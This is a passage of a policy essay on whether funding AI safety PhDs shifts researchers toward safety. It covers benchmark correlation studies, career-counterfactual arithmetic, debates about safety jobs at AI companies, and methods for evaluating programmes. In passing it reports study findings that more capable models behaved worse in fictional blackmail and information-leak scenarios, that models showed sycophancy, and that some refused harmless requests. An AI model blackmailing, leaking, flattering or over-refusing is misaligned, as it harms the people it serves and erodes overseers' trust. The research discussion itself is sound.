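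In the discussion of MATS, one critic raised another objection to counting researchers. The critic distinguished alignment methods that will still work on AI far more capable than people from methods that only work on current models. In the critic's view, the second kind makes current models easier to sell and may stop working when it is most needed, so many people whom MATS counts as alignment researchers are helping capabilities.

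### Human feedback as a test case

The most familiar example of this problem is training language models on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers wanted the method because good behaviour is fairly easy to recognise but hard to write rules for. The method also turned out to be commercially valuable. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which answers questions much more helpfully than a model trained only to predict the next word.

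This is a spillover, a result from safety research that also makes AI systems more capable, or at least more useful. It could speed up capabilities research by bringing in money for larger models. But companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have developed something similar without safety researchers. It is unclear how much sooner they got it because of safety research.

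The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from studies of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. They took 26 chat models and their scores on capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most:

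capabilities score = Σ (model's standardised score on benchmark *b* × weight of *b*)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then checked how closely it matched the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

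| Benchmark | What a model needs to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against another model | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
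| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on the two benchmarks of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlate with capability about as closely as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Some of the best models without chat training even beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A student could therefore raise a model's MT-Bench score and describe the work as alignment, although using a bigger model would also have raised the score.

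These correlations show that making a model more capable tends to raise its score on some safety tests. They do not measure spillovers, in which a safety method makes a model more capable. Finding a spillover would require training the same model with and without the method. The correlations are more useful as a warning about which topics are easy to relabel.

### What newer benchmark studies add

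Later work confirms that the overlap with capability depends heavily on what is being tested. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would choose harmful methods, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a model's score on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had used as a test of alignment. Benchmark researchers disagree on whether pleasing users is alignment or capability, so a funding panel is unlikely to settle the question from a two-page proposal.

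Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents have done and classifies each as safe or unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of academic knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. The scoring method therefore affects how much the benchmark appears to measure capability.

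In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). Together with the results on sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI, this supports the case for funding, because if more capable models behave the same or worse, companies will not fix the problem just by making better models. However, Wang and colleagues used models released in 2024 and 2025, and another striking correlation they found among 7 models disappeared when they tested 18.

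Safety also involves more than one skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results better than one. For example, models that were strict about refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

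For a funder worried about spillovers, the choice of topic probably matters more than the number of students. A thesis on making chatbots more helpful overlaps a lot with capabilities research. A thesis on why capable models resort to blackmail seems to overlap much less, though a student who worked out the answer might also learn something that makes agents more reliable and easier to sell.

### What would the students have done otherwise?

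Whether funding more PhDs helps safety research more than capabilities research depends partly on what the same people would have done without the programme. Most arguments about PhD funding leave this out and compare the graduates who go into safety with those who go into capabilities, which can give the wrong answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 funded students, 35 later work on safety, 40 work on capabilities and 25 do something else. If none of them would otherwise have entered AI, the programme adds 35 people to safety and 40 to capabilities. But if the students end up in the same jobs and, without the programme, 10 would have worked on safety and 55 on capabilities, it adds 25 people to safety (35 − 10) and removes 15 from capabilities (55 − 40).

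To compare the two effects, let *w* be the number of capabilities researchers whose effect one safety researcher cancels out:

net benefit = *w* × safety researchers added − capabilities researchers added

In the ratio argument, *w* is 10. The table gives the lowest *w* at which the programme breaks even under each of four assumptions about the students.

| Without the programme, the 100 students would have done | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Breaks even when *w* is |
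|---|---|---|---|
| No AI research | +35 | +40 | 1.1 |
| 10 safety, 55 capabilities | +25 | −15 | Always beneficial |
| 30 safety, 15 capabilities | +5 | +25 | 5 |
| 40 safety, 20 capabilities | −5 | +20 | Never beneficial |

The programme does worst when it recruits people who were already committed to safety. It could even reduce the number of safety researchers, as in the last row, if some students who would have gone straight into safety jobs lose interest during the doctorate or take a better offer elsewhere afterwards.

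When a doctoral training centre such as York's selects for interest in safety, the most convincing applicants may be those who would have worked on safety anyway. Funding adds most to safety research when it goes to a student who has the skills for a capabilities job but has not yet decided what to work on, and that student may write a less convincing application. A centre could look for such students by recruiting from ordinary machine-learning courses and offering short safety projects before they commit.

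Later career changes can also alter the result. Suppose 20 of the 35 safety researchers move to capabilities after a few years, leaving 15 in safety and 60 in capabilities. If 10 would have done safety and 55 capabilities anyway, the programme now adds 5 to each. Whether it is beneficial then depends on the ratio *w*, though it still passes easily if *w* is 10.

Subtracting spillovers from *w* accounts for them. If each safety researcher also speeds up capabilities half as much as a capabilities researcher would, a *w* of 10 becomes 9.5, which hardly matters. But a *w* of 1.5 becomes 1, which changes a programme that adds 35 to safety and 40 to capabilities from slightly good to slightly bad. Spillovers therefore matter mainly to people who already doubt that safety researchers are especially valuable.

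The model also assumes that every graduate who takes a job adds a person to that side. If companies would have filled 36 of the 40 capabilities jobs with someone equally good, the programme adds only 4 people to capabilities. The same reasoning applies to safety jobs if there are more good applicants than posts.

The evidence doesn't show which row is most accurate. The US estimate of roughly one extra graduate per funded trainee covers doctorates, and someone who doesn't get one can still work at an AI company. People who can get into a good machine-learning programme usually have other ways into AI, so the first row seems unrealistic. A programme that mostly attracts undecided machine-learning students would probably help safety more than capabilities. One that mostly gives committed people a better CV could easily do little good or harm.

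### Do safety jobs at AI companies count?

Of the 35 safety researchers in the model, 20 might work for companies that are also building more capable AI. Some people would count those 20 as a success, while others think they help the companies build it faster.

The answer could affect a large part of the field. McAleese listed only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, about 6% of his total, while someone else who had tried to count guessed that around 55% of people working in safety worked at Anthropic. The two must have used very different definitions, and Anthropic has also grown quickly.

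Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) partly for researchers he had trained. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the AI race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

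Bengio also founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This gives him an interest in recruiting company staff, but it also addresses the practical objection that people who follow his advice to leave may have nowhere to continue their work.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton said he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He believes competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public cannot demand restraint if it cannot see what the companies are doing. His time at Anthropic presumably makes him more useful to METR. A funder that only recorded its graduates' first jobs would miss a move like this.

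Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, opposes telling people to quit AI companies. In *Against SURA* (2026), he coined the acronym for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development but wants a backup plan in case there isn't one. In that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others, then use their lead to do alignment research with very advanced models just before they would have to release them. A six-month lead would give them six months for this research. The plan needs good alignment teams inside those companies, and it would work less well if the best people had left.

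Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI, replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He agreed that a pause probably won't happen and that the world should prepare for that. But he disagreed that resignations necessarily damage the backup plan, and he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm help build support for a pause.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks the backup plan amounts to a plan for one group to dominate AI, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of everyone else. He said he had medium confidence in this argument.

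### Would someone else take the job?

Much of this dispute is about replacement. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so if a safety-minded engineer turns down an alignment job, the company will hire someone just as able who does not care about catastrophic risk. The replacement will work on whatever gets the current model released, while the safety-minded engineer might have pushed for research that also applies to much more advanced AI.

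A commenter pointed out that if replacements were just as good, safety-minded people could leave these jobs to others and do something useful elsewhere. The commenter also doubted the premise, having seen alignment jobs go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt admits that the replacement argument could equally justify taking a capabilities job. Halberstadt has no clear answer to this, but thinks capabilities work is plainly harmful and alignment work is a closer call.

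The argument is also weaker for PhD graduates. Halberstadt writes for people whose alternative is an ordinary software job, and tells anyone with a more useful safety job elsewhere to keep it. Someone with a new doctorate in AI safety may well be able to do a postdoc on the subject or join an independent evaluator.

People can also move towards the companies without making a deliberate choice. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, thinks that funding and status draw safety researchers towards the leading companies and make junior researchers reluctant to criticise those companies. He has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a fast way into a company. This is hearsay, but a safety PhD could attract applicants for the same reason.

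In the invented example, much depends on the answer. Suppose again that 20 of the programme's 35 safety researchers work for AI companies. In the case where 10 students would have done safety research without the programme, suppose 5 of them would also have worked for AI companies.

| How one counts safety jobs at AI companies | If no student would have entered AI | If 10 would have done safety and 55 capabilities |
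|---|---|---|
| As safety | +35 safety, +40 capabilities | +25 safety, −15 capabilities |
| As neither | +15 safety, +40 capabilities | +10 safety, −15 capabilities |
| As capabilities | +15 safety, +60 capabilities | +10 safety, no change in capabilities |

Someone who counts all company safety work as capabilities research could still support the programme in the right-hand column. To support the one in the left-hand column, they would need to think that one safety researcher outweighs four capabilities researchers.

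It makes more sense to judge these jobs by what people do in them. Someone who can delay a dangerous release, or who publishes a method that other companies adopt, is probably adding to safety, while someone who spends the year making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests is mostly improving a product, though the two might have the same job title. A funder could ask its graduates what they have published and whether they had any say over releases, although their employers may not let them answer.

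### Do companies set the agenda anyway?

PhD funding might also make little difference in either direction. Companies own most of the computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, decide how many safety researchers to employ, and can offer far more money than a university. If a company has decided to hire 50 safety researchers, training another 35 may only increase competition for those 50 jobs. During their PhDs, students will have chosen thesis topics they think the company wants.

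The 2024 MATS extension fellows had difficulty getting jobs at leading AI companies, which gives this view some support. But the commenter who saw alignment jobs go unfilled may also be right. There could be plenty of applicants but too few with the experience to lead a project, which a good PhD is supposed to provide.

Companies have less control over graduates who work elsewhere. Universities, METR, LawZero and the UK's AI Security Institute can employ safety researchers even when companies don't want to hire them. The French study of AI theses suggests that researchers can keep working on their thesis topic after the funding ends, though it has no separate results for safety.

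A funded student also does several years of research before any company hires them, and can choose questions that companies have little reason to ask. A developer that reports only its accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ has nothing to gain from showing that the score may be measuring reasoning. Checking this takes a lot of patience and access to a range of models, but it doesn't require training a new one, so a student can do it on a university's budget.

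If a shortage of jobs outside the companies limits the field, a government could pay for some of those jobs as well as PhDs. Stipends and fees for 100 UK students cost about £10.8 million. Funding 60 students instead would leave £4.3 million for research posts, enough to employ 18 graduates for three years at an assumed cost of £80,000 a year each.

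## How could one measure whether a programme changed the field?

To find out whether a PhD programme in AI safety has changed the field, an evaluator has to choose something to count, then compare the people or departments that got the money with similar ones that did not. Evaluations of UK doctoral training centres have mostly relied on students' accounts of their experience instead.

### What could an evaluator count?

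| Outcome | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the PhD | Whether the money produced a trained researcher | The subject, and students who left early for a safety job |
| Thesis topic | What the student worked on while the money lasted | Relabelling, and everything after the PhD |
| Papers | Whether the graduate still does research, and on what | Research that companies keep to themselves |
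| Patents | Whether anyone turned the work into technology | Safety tests and other work that nobody patents |
| First job | Who hired the graduate | What the graduate does there, and later moves |
| Topic five years on | Whether the graduate stayed in the field | Graduates who no longer publish |

A funder trying to build up a field should care most about the last row, but it takes the longest to measure. Students who start a four-year PhD in 2028 will reach that point in 2037.

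### Who has the information?

For a fair comparison, an evaluator needs to know who applied and was turned down. Funders and universities have this information but rarely publish it, and funders such as EPSRC mostly publish totals. NSF is an exception, because it names both the winners of its graduate fellowship and the applicants who received an honourable mention but no money.

Outside researchers can learn a lot from library catalogues and databases of papers and patents. With access to confidential government records, they can also follow people who never publish. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used university payment records to identify people paid from NIH grants, then looked for them in tax records and the 2020 census. It studied laboratories that relied on one large NIH grant and had it renewed. When the new money came more than 30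 days late, the labs' graduate students and postdocs became 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US. About 70% of that increase came from people who had left the country.

Tax records show who employs graduates and how much the graduates earn, but not what they work on, so an evaluator would still have to ask the graduates.

### Linking UK theses to later papers

Since February 2026, the UK has had a dataset that could support this kind of work. In *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation*, Chen, Lawson and colleagues started from EThOS, the British Library's catalogue of doctoral theses, which covers about 98% of UK PhDs. From it they took the 347,838 people who completed a PhD in any subject between 2000 and 2020.

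The catalogue had large gaps. It had abstracts for 97% of the theses from 2020 but only 36% of those from 2000. More than half of the theses from 2010 onwards had no supervisor listed, so the researchers searched university library pages and the theses' acknowledgements. This cut the share with no known supervisor to 18.7%.

They then searched Scopus, a database of scientific papers, for authors with the same name as each graduate, after standardising the names and allowing for initials and swapped name orders. They found at least one possible author for 96% of graduates, but many of these were different people with the same name. The researchers kept only authors who had a link to a UK institution and had published something between five years before the PhD and three years after it, which left 1.5 million possible matches.

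To choose among possible matches, people checked 19,482 of them by hand and marked each as true, false or uncertain. The researchers used 90% of these to train a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. The model used ten features, such as whether the supervisor was a co-author and how closely the paper titles resembled the thesis title.

On the remaining 10%, 96.7% of the matches the program accepted were correct (precision), and it found 92.3% of the correct matches (recall). Recall here covers only matches that had passed the earlier filters, which would already have excluded someone who first published four years after the PhD.

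The final dataset has papers for 213,825 graduates, about 62% of the total. The rest either never published or were missed by the search, and there is no simple way to tell which. Only 42.6% of engineering graduates published after the PhD. If AI safety graduates were similar, an evaluator who relied on papers would lose track of more than half of them, including some still doing safety research.

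The dataset may also overstate retention. The program looks for papers that resemble the thesis, so it may find people who stayed on their topic more easily than people who left it.

The dataset also stops too early to evaluate the UK's safety centres. STAI took its first students in 2019, so none of them could have finished a four-year PhD by 2020. Extending the dataset would not help much. The British Library last updated the catalogue in November 2023, around the time those first students were due to finish, so most of STAI's roughly 60 graduates will be missing. But an evaluator could collect the theses of such a small group from King's and Imperial and look up each person by hand.

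### Which theses are about safety?

Even broad subjects are hard to assign automatically. The catalogue listed no subject for 13% of the theses from 2020. Chen and colleagues filled some of these gaps using the graduates' papers and the rest using a machine-learning program that picked the right discipline out of 19 about 72% of the time. Telling a safety thesis from a capabilities thesis is harder, because the difference can lie in what the author hoped to achieve.

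*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 491,896 US dissertations from 2000 to 2019. The model first wrote a one-sentence summary of each dissertation's motivation, task and method. It then marked whether each dissertation belonged to each of 18 technology areas that the White House considers critical, and did the same for narrower subfields. One AI subfield covers safety, trust, security and responsible use, and another covers generative AI and large language models.

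The researchers told the model to leave claims about impact out of its summaries. That might remove some relabelling, such as a closing line about how faster image recognition will make cars safer. But the summaries still include each paper's stated motivation, and a student who wanted a safety funder's money would probably mention safety there too.

There is no list of correct answers to check the model against, and the researchers point out that experts might disagree about the answers. They did test the results for quantum science and found that universities with more quantum dissertations also published more quantum papers, with a correlation of 0.9. This is reassuring about university totals, but it does not show how often the model misclassified individual dissertations.

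Errors in classifying individual theses matter a great deal when the category is rare. Suppose 200 of a country's 10,000 AI theses are about safety. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would find 190 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 theses. Only 28% of the 680 flagged theses would be about safety.

The table shows the count in two cases. In the first, the number of safety theses then doubles. In the second, that number stays the same, but more students mention safety in their abstracts, so the program wrongly flags 7% of the other theses.

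| | Safety theses flagged | Other theses flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 680 |
| Safety theses double | 380 of 400 | 480 of 9,600 | 860 |
| Only the wording changes | 190 of 200 | 686 of 9,800 | 876 |

The count rises by only 26% when safety theses double, but by 29% when nothing but the wording changes. An evaluator who looked only at the totals could mistake relabelling for a successful programme.

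The evaluator should use the software as a first filter and have people read whatever it flags. At ten minutes each, 680 abstracts would take one person about three weeks. Two readers should judge each thesis without knowing who paid for it, and the evaluator should publish how often they disagreed. The evaluator should also tell the funder if the programme looks successful only under the more generous reader's definition of safety.

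### Comparing winners with people who nearly won

Even good records do not show what the funding caused. Chang and colleagues found that federal support was highly correlated with taking a postdoctoral post, but this may be because agencies support students who already want research careers.

A fairer comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding line. If a funder ranks applicants and pays for them in order until the money runs out, these two groups are probably very similar. If their careers then differ, the money is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

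*Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Rubicon, a Dutch grant that pays for up to two years abroad after a PhD. Of 2,292 ranked applicants, the study focused on 873 who were close to the funding cutoff. Among these, 6% of the winners stopped publishing within five years, compared with 14% of the others. But the winners had slightly better records to begin with. After adjusting for rank, earlier publications and other differences, the gap at the cutoff was less than 1 percentage point and not statistically significant. The study also found no significant effect on the number of papers, citations or co-authors. It suggests that rejected applicants found other ways to start an academic career.

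Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications to NIH from 1980 to 2000 and found that a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of about 20%. The Dutch estimate was also about one extra paper but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the two studies may not disagree much about the number of papers.

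Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, argue that this design does not suit the NIH fellowships. About one in eight funding decisions did not follow the order of the scores, partly because NIH's institutes favoured proposals that fitted their own priorities. The researchers instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores or backgrounds. Winners were 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive a later NIH research award.

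Exceptions like these would be a particular problem for a study of research topics. If a funder passes over a higher-scoring proposal for one that fits its theme better, the winner and the loser already differ in what they want to study.

*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) studied funding for the PhD itself, comparing 3,678 NSF graduate fellows and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005. NSF does not publish applicants' scores, so the researchers could not identify those closest to the cutoff. Instead, they matched people on field, type of university, year, gender and earlier publications. The fellowship raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and of going into an academic research post by 4.3 points, but had no clear effect on getting a tenure-track job. Fellows also published more and were cited more.

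They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to publish with their advisors. This is some evidence against the worry that advisors neglect students who bring their own money.

Bin, Salles-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *How much does a Ph.D. scholarship program impact an emerging economy*, compared holders of PhD scholarships from the São Paulo Research Foundation with rejected applicants, including the best of them. The scholarship holders had more publications and citations, and the gap was much larger when the rejected applicants had found no other scholarship. However, the study included only people who finished a PhD, so it would miss any harm to applicants who gave up after being rejected.

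None of these studies reports whether the money changed what people worked on, but one NSF fellow told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that the award was key to choosing their own research directions, and an advisor said a fellow had helped the laboratory branch out. A researcher could test this fairly easily. NSF's lists name the fellows and the people who received honourable mentions, and a commercial archive has most US dissertations, often with the advisor's name. The researcher could then use topic similarity to check whether fellows' theses were further from their advisors' papers than honourable mention recipients' theses were from their own advisors' papers.

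Comparing individuals can still overstate a programme's effect on the field, because a fellow may take a place that a safety supervisor would otherwise have given to someone else.

### Comparing centres with bids that lost

Comparing whole departments or centres would deal with part of that problem, because it would include every student a supervisor took on. The closest example is *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education*, which evaluated a private foundation's programme for improving doctorates. Starting in 1991, the foundation gave over $80 million to 51 departments at 10 US universities. The study compared these with other departments and found modest improvements in how many students finished and how quickly, partly because the funded departments took fewer and better students. Someone who looked only at completion rates might have credited the new programme design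 for the whole improvement.

Science|Business' *Universities that did not win excellence funding may have been neglected* reports an analysis of French and German government schemes in which universities competed for extra money. The winners produced roughly 22.5 more papers for each extra €1 million, but the additional papers were not more highly cited than usual, which a count of papers alone would not show.

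For UK doctoral centres, an evaluator could start with the 32 AI proposals that UKRI shortlisted in 2023, of which it funded 12. They could compare theses by students of the supervisors named in each bid, before and after the decision. If the winners' students moved towards the bid's theme and the losers' students did not, the centre probably caused the shift. Both groups had the same reason to use the funder's language in their bids, but only the winners had to keep using it afterwards.

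This could show whether themed centres change thesis topics in general, but it would provide little evidence about safety, because only York's and King's bids had safety in their titles, and King's already had a safety centre. The funding decisions may not have followed the reviewers' scores exactly, since research councils also try to balance their portfolios.

### How many students would it take?

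Suppose that 30% of similar students would be working on safety five years after the PhD without a centre, and that a centre raises this to 50%. That would be a very large effect. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting it, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

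Here *a* is 30%, *b* is 50% and *p* is their average, 40%. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives about 93 people in each group.

A centre that takes 12 students a year will have taken 60 after five years. With a comparison group of another 60, the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 61%. Physics World gives a cohort size of around 15 for UK centres, which would still produce only 75 students over the same period.

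With a larger comparison group of 180 people, the centre's 60 students would be just about enough. Popular centres reject many applicants, but most are not close to the admission cutoff. If an evaluator used only the five people just above the cutoff and the five just below it each year, each group would have 25 people after five years. Retention would then have to rise from 30% to about 69% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

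All these numbers assume that the evaluator can find everyone and that each student's career is independent of the others'. Careers within a cohort may not be independent, because friends recruit each other and one supervisor's departure can affect several students. In cohorts of 12, a correlation of just 0.05 between students' outcomes would raise the 93 to about 144 (93 × (1 + 11 × 0.05)).

STAI and SAINTS together will have about 120 students, which is enough for the simple calculation. But the two centres teach quite different things, and the last SAINTS graduates will not reach the five-year mark until the late 2030s. A government that wanted an answer sooner could fund several safety centres at once and follow all their students. It could also choose by lottery among applicants whom reviewers rated about equally, which would make the comparison fair without relying on the exact order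 of the scores. Rejected applicants will be hard to find nine years later, so the centres would need to ask all applicants, at the time they apply, for permission to stay in touch.
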